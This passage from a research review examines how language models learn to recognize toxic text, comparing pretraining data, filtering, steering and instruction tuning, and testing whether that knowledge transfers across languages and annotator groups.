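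More heads had highly accurate probes, which the average doesn't show. This change is more useful because a model doesn't need every head to represent toxicity, and steering usually targets only the best ones. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the model trained without 4chan data and 11 for the model trained with it. The second list includes "stupid" and "worst". But both lists contain names of groups, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second, so the directions may partly reflect which groups are often abused.

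The experiment did not include a model trained on the same amount of harmless forum text. C4 consists of web pages, while 4chan posts are short, informal and argumentative, like many of the texts that toxicity detectors have to classify. Some of the improvement could come from training on more of that kind of writing.

### Toxic pretraining and steering

Adding 4chan text also made the models' own writing more toxic, but made that toxicity easier to reduce. To steer the models, the researchers chose the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations away from toxicity during generation. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. It gives Perspective's toxicity score, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means worse predictions.

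| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
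| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The same steering strength did more damage to the model trained on toxic data, so a fair comparison should compare the models at similar losses. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the model trained on toxic data was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). The advantage of toxic pretraining therefore depends on the test and the steering strength.

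DPO gives clearer support. It raised the loss of both models by about 0.11, but the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic on both tests. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10% and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

### Filtering toxic text out

No one seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model or a different forum. An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, reached a similar conclusion by removing toxic text instead of adding it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered to remove documents with high Perspective scores. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then trained each model on labelled examples from several toxicity datasets and tested it on new examples. One of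 these datasets, DynaHate, contains texts collected in several rounds to be difficult for detectors.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
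| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered the average score by 4.6 points. The loss of text probably doesn't explain the decline, because the models became better at identifying toxicity when Longpre and colleagues instead filtered C4 for quality, removing as much as 55% of it. The inverse filter also removed text and improved the results on all four tests.

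Most of the decline was on DynaHate. The ToxiGen score fell by less than a point, perhaps because training on labelled ToxiGen examples made up for what the model had missed in pretraining. Filtering had a much larger effect on what the models wrote, cutting the rate of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts' toxic prompts from 85% to 55%. A model can therefore become much less likely to write abuse and still learn to recognize most of it.

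*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why the amount of toxic text matters. For each of 25 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, the researchers tested whether a single linear formula could turn the model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". How well the formula worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in pretraining. The formula worked almost perfectly once subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training this happened.

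If toxicity behaves similarly, a linear probe can find it only after the model has trained on enough examples. But Merullo and colleagues didn't experimentally vary the training data, and toxicity is harder to count than a fixed pairing such as a musician and an instrument. "Trash" can be an insult or just mean garbage, so counting the word wouldn't show how many insults the training data contains.

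This difference also affects what a filter can remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining, down to individual tokens. Their largest model then scored around chance on two medical exams. A linear probe on a filtered model could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model, but probes had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models mainly distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. They expect this shortcut to fail for toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words that appear in insults.

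*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering can durably remove knowledge about biological threats but doesn't durably prevent toxicity. It suggests that a model needs precise knowledge to help with a biological weapon but not to be abusive. This may be why even strict filters only partly reduce toxic output. Recognizing a veiled insult probably takes more knowledge than writing a crude one, which would fit the large decline on DynaHate.

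### What a base model has already learned

Researchers can also look for the knowledge in a model before later training begins. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints (saved copies) from the early pretraining of OLMo-2 1B. The probes distinguished morally charged sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". They began to work after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000.

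A harder test used pairs of sentences in which no single word is strongly charged. In one pair, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother in the first sentence and to humiliate him in the second. Probes began to separate these pairs at around step 5,000. They also worked on kinds of sentences that were missing from their training data and shared almost none of its key words. Probes could therefore detect moral words first and moral meaning in context somewhat later, but both long before any safety training. This supports the sceptics' view that word cues are easy to learn, but not the claim that models learn nothing else.

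In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for internal directions that correspond to moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and checked them against Reddit posts that people had labelled. The base models already separated these concerns in ways that matched the labels, and later training changed only parts of that structure.

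Neither study measured toxicity, which is different from immorality. An insult can be morally trivial, and a calm sentence about betrayal isn't toxic. But recognizing contempt for a group surely draws on some of the same distinctions as moral judgment, so it would be surprising if base models had learned about morality and nothing about toxicity.

### Base and instruction-tuned models as judges

The strongest apparent evidence for later training comes from asking models directly whether a text is toxic. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had nine models label 10,000 ToxiGen texts. They told each model to answer only 1 if a text was harmful, toxic, biased or inappropriate, or 0 if it was not.

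| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 53.2% | 0% | 0.734 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 0.7% | 0.764 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 30.5% | 0% | 0.847 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct | 22.6% | 0% | 0.887 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 19.5% | 0% | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
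| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 0% | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.1% | 0% | 0.995 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models consistently outperform their base models at detecting toxicity. But their table allows only one such comparison, because Llama-3.1-8B is the only base model in it. The base version scored 0.734 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.995. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had also been through safety training, scored barely higher than the base model, so later training doesn't guarantee a good judge of toxicity.

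The base model's errors all have the same form. It missed no toxic texts but flagged more than half of the harmless ones, so it may simply have been too ready to answer 1. AUC would normally avoid this problem, but here it can't, because every AUC in the table equals

1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

This is the AUC one gets from final answers of 0 or 1, without the probabilities behind them. Suppose a base model gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.9 for every toxic text and 0.6 for every harmless one. It would answer 1 every time, so the AUC computed from its answers would be 0.5. Ranking the same texts by probability would give an AUC of 1. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore have much of the knowledge its instruction-tuned version has and still produce the result in the table.

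The prompt also favours instruction-tuned models, because a base model has not been trained to obey a request to output a single digit. The OLMo models in the 4chan experiment at least had four worked examples to follow. The nearly perfect scores also call for some caution, since Llama3-70B classified only 77.7% of ToxiGen texts correctly in an earlier study. The two studies must have differed considerably in their prompts, labels or selection of texts.

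### Adding knowledge or making it easier to express

Later training could improve a judge by teaching it new distinctions, or by teaching it to follow the question and choose a better cut-off without changing what it can tell apart. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found an example of each. The internal direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and later versions of a model, and steering with the base model's direction also worked in the later version, so later training had apparently preserved the distinction between true and false. The direction for refusal differed between versions and transferred poorly, apparently because later training had built a new mechanism for declining requests.

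Knowledge of toxicity may come from both pretraining and later training. DPO left GPT-2's toxic value vectors almost unchanged, which suggests that safety training can alter behaviour without changing the underlying information. But MULI works better with models that resist jailbreaks, so safety training probably strengthens the refusal signal that MULI uses, though not necessarily the model's ability to recognize insults.

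Training aimed specifically at hate speech does improve judgement. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a range of hate speech tasks. It clearly outperformed the original model given the same instructions. The improvement generally extended to datasets left out of training, so the model had not merely memorized each dataset's rules. Adding a few examples to the original model's prompt didn't help. This is the best evidence that later training adds something, though that could be a sense of annotators' usual threshold for hate speech.

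These results suggest that the basic ability to tell toxic text from harmless text more likely comes from pretraining. Changing the pretraining text changes how well a model recognizes toxicity, even when researchers later train every version on the same labels. The evidence that later training adds new knowledge is weaker, because none of these comparisons separates a better ability to distinguish toxic from harmless text from a better cut-off for labeling text toxic.

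Researchers could begin to separate the effects of pretraining and later training with a test that takes little compute. They could give the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same texts and worked examples, then rank the texts by the relative probability each version assigns to 1 and 0, as in self-diagnosis. If the base model's AUC rose close to that of the instruction-tuned version, later training would mostly have changed how the model answers. If a large gap remained, the base model might lack the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge but be unable to use it to answer the question. Probes trained on both versions could help distinguish these two possibilities.

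A full answer requires varying both stages of training. Researchers would pretrain one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with the toxic documents replaced by harmless forum posts. They would test each model as a base model, after instruction tuning on harmless tasks such as cooking and arithmetic, and after further training on toxic examples. The test after instruction tuning matters most, because by then the model can follow the question but has not yet been trained to recognize toxicity. If the model pretrained on ordinary text judged toxicity as well at that point as it did after the toxic examples, and the other model did worse, the knowledge would have come from pretraining. If both models judged poorly until they were trained on the toxic examples and then did equally well, it would have come from later training.

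A model pretrained on clean text might flag abuse only because it looks unfamiliar, a shortcut that Rathi and Radford describe. The test texts would need to rule this out, so researchers could ask the models to tell threats from insults, or an abusive post from a complaint that quotes it. Both texts in a pair would contain the same kind of language, so unfamiliarity would be of little help in telling them apart.

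## Whether the knowledge holds in other languages

Most of the experiments described so far used English, the most common language in models' training data. If models learn about toxicity mainly from pretraining text, they should recognize it less well in languages with little text online. They generally do, but the amount of text explains only part of the difference.

### RTP-LX

Translating an English dataset is a poor way to test this. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts, once translated, scored as more toxic in some languages than in others. Perspective, which did the scoring, may have caused some of the difference. Translation can also move the offensive part of a sentence, so the first half of an English sentence may not match the first half of its Korean equivalent.

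De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) took more care in *RTP-LX*, a dataset of about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. Professional translators adapted 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, swapping American references for local ones where they could. A translator into Haitian French, for example, might replace George Washington with Toussaint Louverture. For languages other than English, the researchers added 50 to 100 prompts that contained no profanity, were hard to translate into English and touched on something sensitive in the local culture. Some of these are not toxic in the usual sense. In Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can bring legal trouble, a question about a monarch's role could lead to an answer that offends some readers.

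Three annotators per language rated each text's overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and rated it from 1 to 3 on seven narrower categories, such as insults, violence and microaggressions. A list of known toxic words and phrases matched 24% of the toxic prompts overall, with a low of 10% in Japanese and a high of 46% in Thai. A model therefore had to recognize more than the listed words to do well.

De Wynter and colleagues gave ten language models the annotators' instructions with some examples added. They counted how often each model chose exactly the same label as the annotators, and on this measure most models looked acceptable. They then calculated weighted kappa, which corrects for chance:

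κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The weighting makes a disagreement between 1 and 3 count more than one between 1 and 2. A yes-or-no example shows why the two measures can differ. Suppose annotators find a microaggression in 20 of 100 prompts. A model that always answers "no" agrees with them on 80. Its observed disagreement is 20%, the same as the disagreement expected by chance when every answer is "no", so κ = 1 − 0.20/0.20 = 0.

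Another model flags 15 of the 20 microaggressions and 15 of the other 80 prompts. It agrees with the annotators on 80 prompts, as does the first model, which detected no microaggressions. But the second model answers "yes" 30% of the time, so chance would produce a disagreement of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%, and κ = 1 − 0.20/0.38 = 0.47.

Llama Guard behaved much like the model that always answers "no". It had the highest exact agreement of the ten models and almost the lowest kappa. De Wynter and colleagues suspect that it mostly repeated one label. Since it raised almost no false alarms, that label was probably the harmless one.

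Pairs of human annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at 0.22 lower, and Gemma 2B was furthest, at 0.54 lower. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were scored against the annotators' majority vote.

The models detected insults, violence and sexual content fairly well, but all of them did poorly on microaggressions, bias and identity attacks. The annotators agreed about equally well on every category, so noisy labels don't explain the difference. Many models also tended to label a harm either absent or explicit, skipping the middle of the three-point scale, where a remark such as "where are you really from?" might belong.

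To measure false positives, the researchers tested the models on harmless continuations that the translators had written for the prompts. Llama Guard gave almost none of them a label above the lowest, while Gemma 2B did so for up to 40%. Llama Guard's low rate is weak evidence of accuracy if it rarely flags any text.

Every model agreed with people less in languages that have less online text, by up to around 10%. This probably understates the problem, because the "low-resource" group consists mostly of languages such as Danish, Hebrew and Thai, which have far more text than Amharic or Twi. The paper's list of languages also wrongly puts Standard Chinese among those with very little data. If the analysis used that list, the trend is less reliable.

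### Newer models in Southeast Asia

The models in RTP-LX date from 2024 or earlier. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and on four languages from an earlier dataset for Singapore. Each test case is a short statement built from a template, such as a threat with the name of a local group inserted. Native speakers checked the cases, and the researchers kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. The table gives F1, in percent, for models without extra training.

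| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | DeepSeek | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 59.4 |
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
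| Singlish | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

The model matters more here than the language. OpenAI's o3 did better in Tamil than in Mandarin or Singlish, a variety of English. The languages aren't strictly comparable, since only Mandarin and Singlish have extra tests with disguised spellings. Still, o3's lowest score was 80.2, so a strong model can recognize a good deal of hate speech in all eight languages. Real posts would be harder than short statements on which everyone agrees.

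The models were good at recognizing threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They had the most trouble with slang, sentences that negate a hateful statement, and sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Llama-3 also had trouble with such quotations in English, so a model that misjudges them in Thai may still understand the Thai text.

Further training on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language helped most in the languages where the open models had been weak. Pangea, a multilingual model not previously trained on Tagalog, improved from 53.8% to 67.8% in that language. But Gemma's score in Mandarin fell from 77.0% to 65.0%. Training on local posts can teach a model local insults, but it can also teach a standard for toxicity that differs from the one used in the test.

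### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Many people mix languages when they write online. A Hindi speaker might type "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" (what do I have to do to get this loan?), which combines Hindi with an English word and spells all of it in Latin letters. Such spellings vary from writer to writer, so a particular spelling of an insult may be rare in a model's training data.

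Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, created texts like this by mixing English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, and tested 19 models on seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% on the English versions and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed ones, while a small Mistral model's score fell by 17.5 percentage points. Toxicity detection was among the tasks with the lowest accuracy.

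That low accuracy may have more to do with the texts than with toxicity. Das and colleagues planned three levels of mixing and measured the share of English words replaced at each. The shares were 3%, 8% and 9% for sentiment analysis but 85%, 81% and 98% for toxicity, so all three toxicity versions contained little English. The toxicity texts were therefore much harder to read than those for most other tasks, and they can't be used to measure how accuracy changes as mixing increases.

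Detectors built for English are also unreliable on such text. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) presents ToxGate, which learns when to rely on an English toxicity score and when to use other evidence, such as a score for abuse in Indian languages. This helped slightly in tests on unfamiliar datasets, where 88.3% of the texts ToxGate ranked in the most suspicious tenth were abusive, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary detector.

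### Moving a toxicity detector between languages

Training a detector on a model's internal states in English and testing it in other languages is a more direct way to find out whether the model represents toxicity similarly across languages. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* does this with Gemma 2 9B. The table compares the F1 of classifiers trained on English with the F1 of those trained on the test language. The overlap is the number of features that appear in both languages' lists of the 20 most useful, divided by the number that appear in either list.

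| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on test language | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.06 |

The Russian result is good evidence of a shared signal, since a list of English swear words would help little in Russian. The low Chinese score might suggest that the signal gets weaker in languages less like English. *Qwen-Scope* supports this idea, as its English toxicity features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The features transferred better in the larger of its two models, and the languages shared most features in the middle layers.

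German doesn't fit this pattern, because the English classifier did far worse on it than on Russian, which is much less similar to English. Translating the texts into English hardly changed the scores, which were 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese. If the model had simply read German or Chinese badly, translation should have helped. The German and Chinese collections may contain different kinds of abuse from the English one, or their annotators may have applied a different standard. Labels may also explain why GPT-4 did so badly on Korean contentious questions. But translation can soften an insult, so the translation experiment doesn't rule out a difference between the languages themselves.

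### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

For languages with very little text, most of the evidence from models' internals concerns harmful requests. Models refuse far fewer of these requests in such languages than in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

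Aziz and colleagues then used the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the well-resourced languages to rank requests in the others. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, even where the model usually failed to refuse harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted, often putting the harmful requests below the level at which models refuse. One or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to choose a better cut-off. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect that a request is harmful but don't refuse it.

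Balani and Panda (2026) object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this test was too easy, because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations, first with easily separated requests and then with XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests have similar wording. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

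| Language | Easy requests | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern. Poor translation can't fully explain it. When Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English, the results matched the originals about equally well for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

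Tokenization might also explain part of the loss in accuracy. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, but only about one in Mandarin, so the meaning of a Telugu sentence is spread over many more tokens. But Hindi lost much less accuracy than Amharic, even though it needs slightly more tokens. With only nine languages besides English, the researchers could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

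The results are harder to interpret because Balani and Panda trained each probe on all 450 English requests and then tested it on translations of the same requests. The probe had thousands of weights, so it could have memorized the English answers. If it did, it would succeed in French because the model gives a French sentence nearly the same vector as its English original, and fail in Amharic because the vectors differ. The failure would then show that the model understands Amharic less well, but not that it lacks knowledge of harm in particular. Testing on translations of requests that weren't used to train the probe would rule out this explanation.

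### Literal and local versions of a request

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect of local context in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then rewrote each question to suit local ways of speaking. If models understood these languages but missed local references, the corrected translations should have produced a much stronger signal of harm than the rewritten ones.

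The researchers measured the distance between harmful and safe English requests along one direction, then calculated what share of that distance remained in each African language. The share depended far more on the language than on whether the questions were literal or local. In Llama, the share for Swahili was 27% for the literal questions and 28% for the local ones. Almost everywhere else it was below 10% for both versions, and the two never differed by much more than three percentage points.

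The signal can still be useful when the share is small. Suppose harmful and safe requests are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Twi. If the scores within each Twi group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is still about 0.92. This is how Aziz and colleagues could find a usable signal where Oppong and colleagues found a weak one.

But some of the shares were negative, meaning harmful questions scored lower on average than safe ones. This happened for Swahili in Qwen2.5, although Aziz and colleagues found a useful signal for Swahili in the same model. The two studies used different requests, and Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages instead of one. The disagreement will remain unexplained until someone runs both methods on the same requests.

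### Detoxifying in English only

The best evidence that models use the same mechanisms for toxic wording in different languages comes from training. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO to several models using 24,576 pairs of English continuations, the same data that Lee and colleagues used on GPT-2. They then gave the models toxic prompts from RTP-LX in 17 languages. The table gives the average percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

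| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power. The text also became somewhat less fluent. In mGPT, perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7.

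To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues used an English probe to find the 100 value vectors in mGPT that were closest to a toxic direction. Of the corresponding neurons, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of these promoted words with related meanings in many languages at once, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian. The neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and became less active in all of them after the English training.

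Reducing the activation of only these 36 of the 196,608 neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is strong evidence that the neurons can control toxic output in languages the probe was not trained on. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly through them, because the most toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect in the models Yang and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues traced the neurons only in mGPT.

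The training reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Li and colleagues also tested how accurately they could use mGPT's vectors to match a prompt in another language with its English version. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73. English training therefore seems to help most in languages that the model already represents similarly to English.

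*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on English alone gave the lowest failure rates on RTP-LX, 1.56% in well-resourced languages and 0.99% in low-resource ones, compared with 2.30% and 2.16% for training on a balanced mix of languages. But this training taught the model to refuse, and a model can avoid writing abuse by refusing even if it can't tell one kind of remark from another.

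Making certain words less likely could also fail to reduce culture-specific abuse. Li and colleagues did not measure this, and they could test only languages that Perspective supports, which do not include the languages with the least text.

### Missing concept or missing context

A model might fail to recognize an insult in Twi because it has no concept of toxicity that works in Twi. Or it might have the concept but not know the insulting word, or not know why a reference offends people in Ghana. A note in the prompt could supply a missing word or fact, but a model that can't connect Twi sentences with what it knows about abuse probably needs more training in Twi.

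In widely written languages, missing context better explains models' mistakes. Models recognize open threats and slurs in Indonesian or Vietnamese, and their remaining mistakes involve slang, quotation and implication. In languages such as Twi and Amharic, the small difference between results on Oppong and colleagues' literal and local questions suggests that models have a more basic problem with the language. But those questions were harmful requests, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on insults.

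For such a test, native speakers would write two equally hostile versions of each insult, one that depends on local knowledge and one in plain, common words, in both Twi and English. Each version would be paired with a harmless remark in similar wording, and researchers would compare the model's scores within each pair so that a badly placed cut-off wouldn't be mistaken for ignorance. A model that recognizes the plain insult in English but not in Twi has the concept but can't apply it to Twi text. If it recognizes the plain insult in both languages but misses the local one in both, it lacks the local knowledge. If it misses the local insult only in Twi, it probably doesn't know the Twi expression.

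Researchers could check the diagnosis by adding a short, dictionary-style note that explains the word or reference. Unlike the premises that Su and colleagues added, the note must not be hostile itself. It should also accompany the matching harmless text. If the model then flags the insult but not the harmless text, it had missed the insult only because it lacked the explanation.

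## Whether the knowledge holds across domains, definitions and groups of people

People who share a language still disagree about which remarks are toxic. A model's accuracy therefore depends partly on whose labels count as correct. When a model disagrees with human raters, it may have misunderstood the text or applied a different standard.

### Who rates a text, and what a majority hides

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people in clean, standard English. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table gives the correlation between each trait and a person's average ratings of the prejudiced posts.

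| Rater's trait | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |

Squaring the last correlation shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found these posts. The rater's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White participants rated it 3.59.

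Which group was stricter depended on the kind of post. Conservatives were more lenient towards the prejudiced posts but rated swearing as more offensive. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had six people rate each of 571 posts, as might be done for a typical dataset. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

A majority label hides these differences. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another find a post toxic. On a panel drawn equally from both groups, 55% will call it toxic on average, so the label is usually "toxic". If only three in ten panel members come from the first group, the average falls to 45% and the label is usually "not toxic", even though nobody has changed their opinion. Real panels can be much narrower. All 16 annotators of the benchmark in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were men from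 the same country with training in machine learning.

### Whose judgements models match

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with raters of different genders, ages, races and levels of education. It compared whole sets of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws governing women's bodies as 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, although the women disagreed much more than the men.

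The measure of similarity is

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps each rating must move) / 4.

Turning the men's ratings into the women's takes four steps in total, or one per rating, so the similarity is 0.75.

The models matched White and college-educated raters best when the prompt contained no demographic information. Instruction-tuned models were 0.047 more similar to White raters than to Black raters, which is about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group is a poor substitute for asking its members, because it tended to move the model's ratings further from the group's real ones, especially for offensiveness.

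Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that raters' demographics had little effect on whether a model agreed with them. Across three models and four datasets, the estimated probability that a model would agree with one group over another ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. Disagreement among the raters was a far better predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them.

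The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and in both the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters. On another toxicity dataset, Brown and colleagues found the models' ratings closer to those of non-White raters, so the closer match with White raters may come from the collection rather than the models. But Brown and colleagues grouped all non-White raters together, which could hide a gap that affects only Black raters.

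Newer models seem to disagree with people more about where to draw the line than about which comments are worse. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Their statistical model separates a comment's hatefulness from a rater's reluctance to call it hateful. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree",

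ln(p(stronger answer) / p(weaker answer)) = hatefulness − difficulty of the question − reluctance − threshold for the answer.

If a rater is equally likely to choose either answer, one extra unit of reluctance lowers the share of stronger answers from 50% to 27%.

A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the models had higher thresholds for saying that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence, and their thresholds also varied with the group the comment attacked. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds.

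Combining several models may not remove such differences. *StereoTales* (2026) compares models' ratings of how harmful various stereotypes are with those of 247 British raters. The models' average rating was only about 0.11 points lower than the raters', but the gap varied widely depending on the trait the stereotype was about. American, European and Chinese models shared this pattern, so a panel of them would probably show it too.

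### Predicting what a group thinks

A model can also estimate how many people in a group would find a comment toxic, which doesn't require it to adopt their standard. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates for 120 comments with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women's opinions, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as averaging the answers of three to five women.

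That is an easy standard to meet. If 40% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four random answers is typically off by √(0.4 × 0.6 / 4) = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. The models were still more accurate than individual people who were asked to make the same estimate, including people estimating the views of their own gender.

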